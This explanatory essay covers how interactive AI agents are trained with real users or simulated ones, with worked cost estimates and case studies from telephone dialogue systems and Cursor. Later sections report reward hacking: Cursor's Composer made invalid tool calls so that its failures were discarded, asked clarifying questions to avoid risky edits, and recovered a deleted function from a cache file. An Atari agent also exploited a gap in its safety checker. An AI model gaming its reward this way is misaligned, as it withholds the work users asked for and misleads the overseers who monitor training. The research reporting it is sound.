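# Training interactive AI agents with real people, and with models of users in their place

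## How an agent learns when part of its environment is a person

An interactive agent is a program that completes tasks by exchanging messages with a person. It may rebook a flight, teach algebra, sell a coffee machine or write the code a user wants, and today it is usually a large language model with access to some software tools. Developers improve such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can both run the attempts and score them. Tutoring and booking need another participant, who can be a real person, which is slow and expensive, or a model of a person, which is fast but somewhat inaccurate. Much of the work on training interactive agents concerns how to divide the attempts between the two.

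### One booking, in the terms of reinforcement learning

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for customer-service agents. In one of its cases, a customer asks an airline's assistant to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules forbid such changes, so the assistant should refuse, then offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

The *state* of the booking at any moment is everything that affects what happens next, including the airline's records, the conversation so far and what the customer wants. The agent takes an *action*, either a message to the customer or a call to one of the airline's tools (search for flights, cancel a reservation). Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities of the possible next actions, and training adjusts them by changing the model's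 parameters. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task by the current policy, from the first turn to the end. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, here 1 if the booking ended as it should have and 0 if not.

The *transition function* gives the probabilities of what happens next, given the situation and the agent's action. In the airline case, it has two parts. When the agent calls a tool, a Python function changes the database, and the same call on the same database always has the same result. When the agent sends a message, the customer replies, and no programmer can write a rule for that reply, which might be agreement, a complaint, a question about the refund, or an unexpected second request.

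Training goes in rounds. The current policy produces some rollouts, an update changes the policy, and the new policy produces the next rollouts. *On-policy data* is experience that comes from the same version of the agent as the one being updated. Older conversations are less useful because they show how people responded to an earlier version of the agent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, compares two copies of a small model. One learned from correct solutions that the model had produced before this training began, and the other learned from correct solutions that it produced during training. The two did about equally well at first, but the copy with fresh solutions did clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point. Producing fresh solutions to a mathematics problem takes only computing time, whereas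 fresh conversations with customers require *human sessions*, each of which is one complete interaction between the agent and a real person.

### The customer replies, and the customer judges

The customer in the booking affects training in two ways. The customer's replies are part of the transition function, and the customer's satisfaction can be a source of reward. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines these two roles separately in simulated users, because a model can resemble people in one but not the other.

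A developer can hand over either job without the other. In τ-bench, the language model GPT-4 plays the customer from a written instruction, and an ordinary program gives a reward of 1 only if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contained the facts the customer asked for. The simulated customer doesn't rate the agent, so the reward can miss behavior that a real customer might well object to. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may still score 1 after breaking the shop's rules by processing a return without waiting for the customer's confirmation.

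When an agent helps someone with an essay, there is no database to show whether it succeeded. For open-ended conversations like this, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to play the user and two others to grade the finished conversation from 0 to 10.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for personal assistants that treats each user reply as both the next state and evidence about the last action. For example, a user who asks the same question again probably did not get an answer. A separate model uses each reply to score the assistant's last action as +1, −1 or 0. Some replies also contain a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", which the system turns into a hint about what the better response would have been.

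A *user model* is any model that produces a user's next response in place of a person. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, treat each turn between an agent and a user model as two random draws, one after the other. In simplified notation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} \sim u(m \mid h_t, a_t, c)$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message. The agent's response $a_t$ is drawn from the policy $\pi$, which has parameters $\theta$. The user's next message $m_{t+1}$ is drawn from the user model $u$, and $c$ is the context of the task, such as the user's situation and aims. Training searches for the $\theta$ with the highest average reward over the conversations that $\pi$ and $u$ produce together. This average depends on both $\pi$ and $u$. The same policy will have different conversations with a real person, so the best policy for the user model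 is not guaranteed to work well with people.

The context $c$ appears in the user's half of the notation and not in the agent's. The customer knows the goal and the agent has to find it out, a condition that reinforcement learning calls *partial observability*. One of the shopping tasks in τ-bench shows how much can hang on it. A customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will allow only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent starts with none of this. It gets an opening message, and the correct final database depends on a preference that may come out only if the agent asks. (The customer is partly in the dark too: the simulated customer cannot see the agent's tool calls, only what the agent reports about them.)

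Suh and colleagues use the same asymmetry in open conversation. They have a language model summarise what the user wanted in a real conversation, then give that summary to the user model and the judges but never to the assistant. The judges can then grade whether the assistant reached the user's underlying aim, even if the user worded it badly.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older preference-based training of chatbots, in which an episode begins with one prompt and ends with one response. The score doesn't depend on how the user would have replied, so this training gives a model little reason to ask a question that would lead to a better result several messages later.

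### What a program allows and a person does not

Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, attribute the recent success of reinforcement learning to a simple recipe of generating many attempts at tasks where software can verify success, then reinforcing the ones that do well. Software can check whether a mathematics answer is right and whether code passes its tests. The environment in which an agent writes code is also a program, so a developer can run as many copies as the budget allows. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, ran hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once to train its agent to use the editor's tools.

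Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) point out in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that a researcher who controls a simulator can run parallel copies of it, reset it to any chosen state, and try one action several times from the same state to see how the outcomes vary. Nothing that happens in the simulator has consequences outside it. In deployment, the practitioner does not control how the environment behaves, and their two examples of such environments are people and physical machinery. This difference can mislead practitioners choosing an algorithm. PQN, which has impressive results on video games, uses up to 1,024 copies of a game at once, and Vandergrift and colleagues warn that it may not perform as well in a single environment.

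A real customer cannot be reset between attempts, because they remember the first one. Once the assistant has told them that basic economy tickets do not allow changes, they will still know this when a second attempt begins.

An agent also cannot train on several copies of the same customer at once. Vandergrift and colleagues count a product's whole body of users as one environment, even when thousands of them are talking to the assistant at the same time. On their account, running that environment in parallel would mean having several such products, each with its own users. The distinction matters because, although a large product may get all the volume it needs from thousands of conversations an hour, no two of them start from the same person in the same situation.

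People also read, think and type at their own pace, and extra hardware does not speed them up. Reinforcement learning requires bad attempts, and these can harm real users. A policy may learn to ask before cancelling a booking only after it has cancelled one without asking, and a real customer would then lose their seat. In a simulator, only the quality of the final policy need matter, but with real people the rewards during training matter too, because they reflect how well each person was served.

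### Why GRPO needs the same starting point several times

Phan and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It takes one task, lets the policy attempt it $G$ times, and scores each rollout against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

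$R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$, its *advantage*, is positive if that reward is above the group's average. The update makes the agent's words in the better rollouts more probable and its words in the worse ones less probable, within a limit on how far a single update can move the policy. Suppose one of four attempts at the basic economy case succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The average serves as an estimate of the task's difficulty, so every rollout in the group must begin from the same point. If the successful attempt had met an easygoing customer and the other three had met customers with impossible demands, the policy would be rewarded for having an easier customer. When all the rollouts in a group score the same, as *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) notes, the advantages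 are zero and the policy learns nothing. A group of one always has zero advantage because its average equals its only reward.

The number of rollouts a group needs is less settled. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which trains agents through dialogue, uses groups of four independent conversations in the same scenario, all with the same unchanging model as the partner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a finding that groups of two match or beat groups of sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. Groups of two would require far fewer rollouts, but GRPO would still be unsuitable for use with people, since the same customer would have to arrive twice with the same request and no memory of the first visit.

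Chance can also distort an agent's rewards. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) studies agents whose tools fail at random, where one rollout may score worse than another in its group only because it hit an outage. Its method draws the schedule of faults once for each group, so that every rollout faces the same faults. A developer can control software this way, but not a customer's mood. Reinforcement learning from real people therefore needs a baseline that doesn't depend on comparing rollouts within a group, such as a running average of past rewards or a second model's prediction of the reward a situation usually yields.

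### Three routes

In *live training*, an agent learns from real people as they use it. They supply the replies, and usually the reward too, through ratings, corrections or ordinary behaviour. Cursor has trained the part of its editor that suggests a programmer's next edit this way, based on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. OpenClaw-RL lets an assistant keep serving its users while a separate process updates it from their replies, though Wang and colleagues tested the personal-assistant part on simulated users. A single user provides only a few sessions at a time, whereas OpenClaw-RL can use hundreds of parallel environments when it trains agents for terminals or coding.

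The second route trains the agent against a user model and keeps real people for a short final stage. The user model may be a *prompted simulator*, a general language model instructed to play a user, or a *learned user model*, trained on records of real users. Phan and colleagues use a learned model and freeze it before the agent's training begins. A frozen model can be copied and reset at will, so GRPO works as it does for code. The risk is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between behaviour or results with simulated users and with real ones.

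Researchers differ on how much of a person the model has to reproduce. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, aim for an agent that can simulate every action a specific user might take on a specific task with a specific system. Lin and Tomlin suspect that a partial model is enough if it gets right the behaviours that matter for the task. The lower standard is surely more practical, but it assumes that a developer knows beforehand which behaviours matter, and training is good at exposing the ones that were left out. In Lin and Tomlin's own example, if some odd prompt coerces the simulated user into cooperating, enough reinforcement learning will discover it, whether or not a human would have given way.

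On the third route, the developer keeps updating the user model as the agent improves. The developer trains a user model on real conversations, lets the agent practise against it, then collects some new human sessions with the improved agent and uses them to correct the user model before the next round. The idea comes from work on *world models*, which are learned transition functions that an agent can train in. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that work in text, where the prediction may be a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. A learned user model is a world model that predicts the user's behaviour, and Deep Dyna-Q, a dialogue system from 2018, already trained one alongside its agent. The updates matter because people respond differently as the agent changes. A user model trained only on responses to a clumsy assistant has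 to extrapolate to a good one, and each new batch of human sessions provides some of the missing data.

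## Estimating how many human sessions training needs and what they cost

Anyone choosing among these routes needs a budget first. The number of sessions depends on how many rounds of training, or *update steps*, the run has, how many tasks the policy attempts in each, and how many rollouts it makes per task:

$$\text{sessions} = \text{update steps} \times \text{tasks per step} \times \text{rollouts per task}$$

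$$\text{cost} = \text{sessions} \times \text{hours per session} \times \text{hourly wage} + \text{recruitment} + \text{quality control}$$

Calendar time needs its own estimate, because money shortens it only up to a point.

Suppose a run has 200 update steps, 64 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task. These figures are assumed, but they are close to the published ones below. The run needs 102,400 sessions. If each lasts ten minutes, people spend about 17,000 hours on them. Paying them $15 an hour costs $256,000, or $2.50 a session.

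Recruitment fees add to this cost. Prolific, which finds paid participants online, usually charges companies 42.8% on top of participants' pay, and universities and non-profits 33.3%, according to *Get expert human feedback, fast*. A company's bill would rise to about $366,000.

Some sessions will also be unusable. *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that trained a telephone assistant on live calls. The researchers discarded 193 of 1,274 calls because the caller's verdict on the call disagreed with an objective check. At that rate, a developer would have to buy about 120,700 sessions to get 102,400 good ones, which would cost $431,000, not including staff time to review the conversations.

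How long training takes depends on how many people are available at once, because all 512 sessions in a step have to finish before the update. With 512 people always on call, 200 steps would take about 33 hours. Real recruitment is much slower. For a 2011 telephone experiment, reported in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues collected 2,960 calls from 252 people in 24 days. At that pace, the 102,400 sessions in 200 steps would take more than two years. A larger recruiting effort would be faster, but at the same dozen or so calls per person it would need about 8,700 people.

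### What an hour of a person's time costs

The $15 wage is realistic for a member of the general public. Suh and colleagues paid that much in their 2026 user study, and Prolific recommends at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8. Prolific also charges its fee on bonuses, including any paid for careful work.

People with training experience or professional knowledge cost more. Mercor, which recruits AI trainers, estimates from job listings in *AI Trainer Salary* that they earned an average of $31 an hour in the United States in early 2026, with a middle range of $25 to $33 and more than $100 at the top. Sacra, a market-research firm, reports that the experts Mercor supplies earn more than $85 an hour on average. It also reports that 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend goes to the contractors, so customers pay roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times the wage.

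| Who plays the user | Hourly pay | Cost of the 102,400 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participant, recommended minimum | $12 | $292,000 with the company fee |
| Prolific participant, as in Suh and colleagues' study | $15 | $366,000 with the company fee |
| AI trainer, Mercor's average | $31 | $529,000 in pay alone |
| Expert, Sacra's figure | $85 | $1.45 million in pay, or $2.1–2.4 million to the customer |

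The right row depends on who will use the agent. Almost anyone can play a person looking for a restaurant, but training an agent that helps accountants close a company's books requires accountants, and few of them will be free for ten minutes whenever the next update is due.

### The same run with a simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained their general conversational assistant for about 300 steps, each with 64 tasks and 5 rollouts per task, which makes about 96,000 conversations of up to five user turns. Paying people $15 an hour for ten minutes per conversation would have cost about $240,000. Ten minutes may be too low. Participants in the user study got $10 for an estimated 40 minutes, but that included a practice session and explaining, at every turn, which of two assistants had answered better. If every training conversation took 40 minutes, the pay would be about $960,000.

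With simulated users, the run took about three days on eight A100 processors, or roughly 600 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $1,200, a little over one cent per conversation. A ten-minute session with a person costs about two hundred times as much. This ratio understates the difference between a person and a simulated user, because the $1,200 also covers the assistant's training and the two models that graded it. The simulated user ran on two of the eight processors, so its share was about $300. Building the learned user model took another 120 GPU-hours, a one-off cost of $240 at the same price. The conversations it learned from were already public.

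In addition to the 96,000 training conversations, Suh and colleagues tested the assistant on 10,000 held-out tasks every 20 steps to choose the best version. At one conversation per task, these tests would add about 150,000 conversations, too many to pay people for. They also did 16 full training runs to compare eight simulated users on two sizes of assistant. Paying people for the training conversations in all 16 runs would cost $3.84 million. Suh and colleagues actually used about 11,000 GPU-hours, including early development and restarts after hardware failures, which comes to $22,000 at the assumed price. The cost of repeated runs probably matters more than the cost of one, because developers rarely get the settings right the first time.

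Giving eight people the same written task would not reproduce the groups that GRPO needs, because the people would differ. Suh and colleagues kept the simulated user's personality the same for every rollout in a group. A live run would more sensibly use 512 separate tasks per step, with one rollout each and a baseline that needs no group. The number of sessions and their total cost would stay the same.

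### Why the count is so high

One reason is that a single session carries very little information. Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful booking and 0 for a failure, and one version of an agent succeeds 50% of the time and another 52%. How many sessions would show that the second is better? The usual standard is a 5% significance level (if there is no difference, the test reports one only one time in twenty) and 80% power (if the difference is real, the test finds it four times in five). With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two success rates, each version then needs

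$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.4996}{0.0004} \approx 9{,}800$$

sessions. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number.

| Success rates to tell apart | Sessions per version | Pay for both versions at $2.50 a session |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $1,900 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | $7,800 |
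| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | $49,000 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | $196,000 |

Training works with equally noisy data, although it does not have to pass a significance test at every step. The success rate over the 512 sessions of one step has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the two-point improvement in the example. Some updates therefore move the policy in the wrong direction, and the errors take many steps to average out.

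Long conversations make this worse because each usually gets a single reward at the end. In Suh and colleagues' runs, the assistant could write five responses of up to 2,048 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and one score covered all of them. If the assistant asked a good question in its second response and misread the answer in its fourth, training makes both more likely or both less likely, depending on the score. Separating their effects takes many conversations, some with the good question and some without it.

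Training also has to use some sessions to try actions that may be worse than the current best one, since otherwise it cannot discover anything better. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 post by Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University, explains that companies avoid this exploration because it means showing users inferior outputs. A commercial translation system instead shows each user only the translation it ranks highest. Its records don't show how users would have rated the alternatives, which is information that many standard methods for learning from old records need.

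Finally, sessions go out of date as the agent changes. Suh and colleagues used each step's 320 conversations for four small updates and did not use them again, because the policy had changed. A developer who pays for every conversation would want to reuse them, and can do so to some extent. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) found that a dialogue system could learn from human feedback either continuously or in successive batches, if the developer dealt with possible instabilities in the learning. Large batches mean fewer pauses to recruit people, but by the end of each batch the agent is learning from reactions to an older version of itself.

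### Telephone systems that learned from a few hundred calls

The live experiments of the 2010s look surprisingly small next to these numbers. In 2011, Gašić and colleagues trained a telephone system that helped people find restaurants and pubs in Cambridge. They hired callers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each one a task, such as finding a pub that has a television and allows children. Callers pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end of the call. The system began by choosing its actions at random and updated its policy after every call. After 680 calls, its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy fully trained on a simulated user. Conventional reinforcement learning needed on the order of 100,000 dialogues for a system of this type.

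The experiment could be this small partly because the policy had only four inputs, such as the system's confidence in its best guess about what the caller wanted, and chose among only eleven basic actions. The other reason was that the system used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that treats similar situations as having similar values, so it could learn something about many calls from each one. The method also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, so the system could try actions that looked promising but uncertain without repeating ones that had already proved bad.

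The 2011 result is not evidence that 680 sessions would be enough for a language-model agent, which chooses every word of its reply. Even the small assistant that Suh and colleagues trained has three billion parameters. Scaling up the number of calls in proportion would be wrong, though, because a language model starts out able to hold a conversation and the Cambridge system did not.

The callers' ratings were unreliable. When callers had not received all the information they were supposed to get, they still rated the call successful 57% of the time. This figure was 26% when the system behaved randomly and 68% with the policy trained on a simulated user. The better the system behaved, the less often callers noticed that it had failed. After about 1,500 calls, the success rate according to callers began to diverge from the objective one. Rating errors matter a great deal for training. In simulation,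 Gašić and colleagues found that wrong rewards in 30% of dialogues did far more damage than errors in understanding the user's speech at rates of up to 50%.

The 2013 experiment dealt with this by training the policy only on calls where the caller and the objective check agreed. It also used a richer description of each situation, with 129 features and 16 actions. After 1,000 live calls, the policy succeeded in 96.8% of test calls with people, compared with 93.5% for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues and 91.2% for one trained on 100,000. Gašić and colleagues suspect that the longer training fitted the policy too closely to the simulated user. Training on real calls produced a better policy from far fewer dialogues, although the simulated user followed hand-designed rules and was much cruder than a language model.

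Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management*, needed still fewer live calls because they first trained their system, a small neural network with about 2,600 adjustable weights, to imitate the decisions in 720 recorded dialogues. They then let it learn from 200 live calls by Mechanical Turk workers. Its success rate rose from 94.5% to 98.2%, but each figure comes from only 110 test calls, so the difference could be due to chance. By the formula above, a reliable comparison of those two rates would need about 400 calls per version. The paper's more lasting contribution is its order of training, with supervised learning first, to spare people the worst behaviour, and reinforcement learning afterwards.

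Riou, Jabaian and colleagues (2021) reported a more recent experiment of similar scale in *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Parser*. They trained the part of a dialogue system that interprets what the user says together with the part that decides what to do next. A few hundred live dialogues were enough for the trained system to beat one with handwritten rules.

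### Learning the reward from fewer judgments

Researchers have found very good ways of reducing the amount of judging that people have to do. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are its predicted rewards for the two clips, it treats the probability that a person prefers the first as

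$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

and training adjusts its predictions to fit the choices people actually made. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards, and people have to judge less than 1% of what it does.

With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. Each experiment with real judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. At the American minimum wage, the judging for an Atari game cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the human work much further would help little.

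Their saving depends on an agent being able to play a game millions of times for almost no money. When the environment is a person, every attempt takes up that person's time, whether or not anyone rates it. If half a minute of each ten-minute session in the assumed budget goes to rating the agent, the ratings cost $12,800 in total. Using a reward model that needs only 1% of those ratings would save nearly all of that, but the conversations would still cost about $243,000.

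Experiments with the Cambridge telephone systems show the same limit. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) describes a system that asks callers for a rating only when its reward model is uncertain. This greatly reduced the number of requests, but training still took 500 calls, and 850 in the longer runs. The system in *Learning from Real Users* (2015) also needed 500 calls. A neural network estimated whether each call succeeded without being given the caller's goal, so in principle the system could learn from callers who had no assigned task.

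Translation is easier in this respect because a translation doesn't need a reply. Riezler reports that a reward model trained on 800 human ratings measurably improved a translation system. The reward model can then score any number of new translations without a person present. The nearest equivalent for conversation would also have to supply the user's next message, so it would be a user model.

A reward model also needs fresh judgments as the agent changes, so some of the cost of judging continues after the first few hours. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and it played endless rallies.

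### Paying someone to prevent mistakes

If an agent can cancel real bookings, a developer may want an employee to approve its actions during training. An employee who watches every session in full, at the same wage as the users, doubles the wage bill. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied whether the employee could stop after a while. In their method, a person watches the agent and blocks any action that would be catastrophic. A neural network learns from these decisions and later takes over the watching. They estimate the human time, $C$, as

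$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to check one action, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic actions the network must see in order to recognise them, and $\rho$ is the number of actions a person has to check for each catastrophic one.

Saunders and colleagues tested it on Atari games. In Pong, the "catastrophe" was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. Each check took 0.8 seconds, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough, so the human work took about four hours. Once the agent had mostly learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one action in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that had already learned this would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, and the researchers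 estimated that the human work would take a year or more.

Collecting examples of serious mistakes from a good modern agent would be expensive from the start, because it seldom makes them. Suppose it wrongly cancels a booking in one session out of 1,000, and an automatic checker again needs 120 examples. Someone would have to watch 120,000 ten-minute sessions, which would take 20,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $15 an hour. That is more than all the users in the assumed run would be paid. Staging dangerous situations would be cheaper, which is why Saunders and colleagues recommend looking for catastrophes early.

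The checker may also stop working as the agent learns. In the game Road Runner, an early version seemed reliable for millions of frames. Then the agent learned to die in the top corner of the screen, which let it repeat an easy level for more points. The checker did not classify that position as dangerous. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the checker's training data, the death rate fell by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

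### What a larger budget cannot fix

Some difficulties would remain even if the sessions were free. A person can't repeat a conversation without remembering the first one. Early policies also waste people's time. In one of the first calls to the 2011 Cambridge system, a caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system gave its phone number. The caller asked again, and a little later the system said the caller was looking for a French restaurant. Paid callers put up with this, but customers would hang up. Su and colleagues mention poor early performance as one reason most commercial dialogue systems still relied on handwritten rules in 2016.

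Practicing on a simulated user first can spare people this stage. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) compares live training from scratch with live training after 5,000 simulated dialogues, and only the callers who trained the system from scratch had a long run of bad calls. Today's language models converse sensibly from the first session, so less of the early training is wasted, but they can still make mistakes such as canceling the wrong ticket.

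Paid participants also differ from the people who will eventually use the agent. Despite its title, *Learning from Real Users* used Mechanical Turk workers because, as a footnote explains, the researchers had no product that would attract real users. A worker with an assigned task may forget part of it, and loses nothing if the agent fails. Suh and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by letting participants choose a writing topic they knew something about. This is possible when the task is to write a blog post, but hardly possible when it is to deal with a missed flight. Companies with heavy traffic, such as Cursor, do not need to pay participants or have them role-play, but most developers do not have that traffic when they begin training.

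Long tasks make training slow whatever the budget. If an agent works with someone for two hours before either of them knows whether the project succeeded, 200 update steps take at least 400 hours, however many people take part at once. If the agent is an algebra tutor and the reward is an exam result six weeks later, 200 consecutive steps would take 23 years. Ten steps with twenty times as many students in each would take about fourteen months and use the same number of sessions, but the tutor could change how it teaches and see whether the change helped only ten times.

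## Training on a deployed product's users and on their recorded conversations

A company with a deployed product can collect sessions from its own users without paying them or assigning them tasks. Training on these sessions is feasible when traffic is heavy, tasks are short, and users reveal what they think of the result through normal use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds a similar pattern in commercial reinforcement learning generally. Companies deploy it more often where repeated decisions produce dense records and frequent feedback, and they usually confine it to one narrow part of a larger system.

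*AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The system's policy learns from whether shoppers click on its suggestions. The developers tested daily updates to the policy in a ten-day *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. The daily updates raised the click rate.

### Cursor Tab: one suggestion, one keypress

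The most detailed accounts of live training for language models come from Cursor. (The product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but these accounts use the old name.) Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day.

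Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to know when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had one in 2022 that used 11 features of the situation and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Jackson and colleagues put the decision into the reward instead. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the probability that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

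$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is higher than the 0 for showing nothing only when $p$, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%. A developer who wanted a different threshold $t$ would give $1 - t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

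The update follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, and $a$ is the suggestion, or the decision to show none. Training makes each observed action more or less probable in proportion to its reward, and averages the effects over many users. Tab's training therefore requires only one attempt per situation, rather than the groups of attempts from the same starting point that GRPO uses.

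The formula holds only for on-policy data, so Cursor releases each new version to its users before the next step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests, although only some lead to a suggestion. The run in the earlier budget used 512 of its 102,400 paid sessions in each step.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now see 790 and accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Most or all of this change could come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Withholding 21% of suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would raise the accept rate by 27% even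 if the remaining suggestions were no better than before.

Tab is close to the easiest case for live training. The user responds with a single keypress that also serves as the reward, so training can ignore nearly everything about how a person would continue the exchange. A bad suggestion distracts the programmer only for a moment, so exploration does little harm.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

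Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request, so its tasks are longer than Tab's and its mistakes matter more. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights and tests the new version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, which contains tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If no results are significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users and the next cycle begins.

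The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make progress harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits by the trained version were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or margins of error. A company needs a great many users to detect changes this small, but it can repeat the training cycle several times a day and accumulate the gains.

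During training, Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without helping anyone, which is called *reward hacking*. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

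The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being good then has an expected reward of −0.4, so asking a question scores higher. The same arithmetic makes Tab stay silent, which is what users want there, but a programmer who asks Composer for a change usually wants the change. Nothing in the reward reversed the incentive, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable.

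### Why Cursor wants real users, and where it still simulates

Cursor's main argument for live training is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Simulated coding environments have worked very well for the company, but any model of the user introduces errors that training on real users avoids. Jackson and colleagues add that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, which makes each attempted hack something like a bug report.

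This second argument is only partly convincing. Both of Composer's hacks raised its reward, and an engineer had to change the rules. Users' objections help only if they affect the reward or if someone monitoring the training notices them. These objections are probably more reliable in programming than elsewhere, because users usually notice when code doesn't work.

Cursor still does most of its training in simulation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in environments that closely imitate real sessions, with several rollouts for each task. Additional rewards cover some of what a user would care about, such as coding style, clear communication and not leaving to-do items unfinished. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had. It also describes a hack in a task where no user would have been present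 to object. The model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

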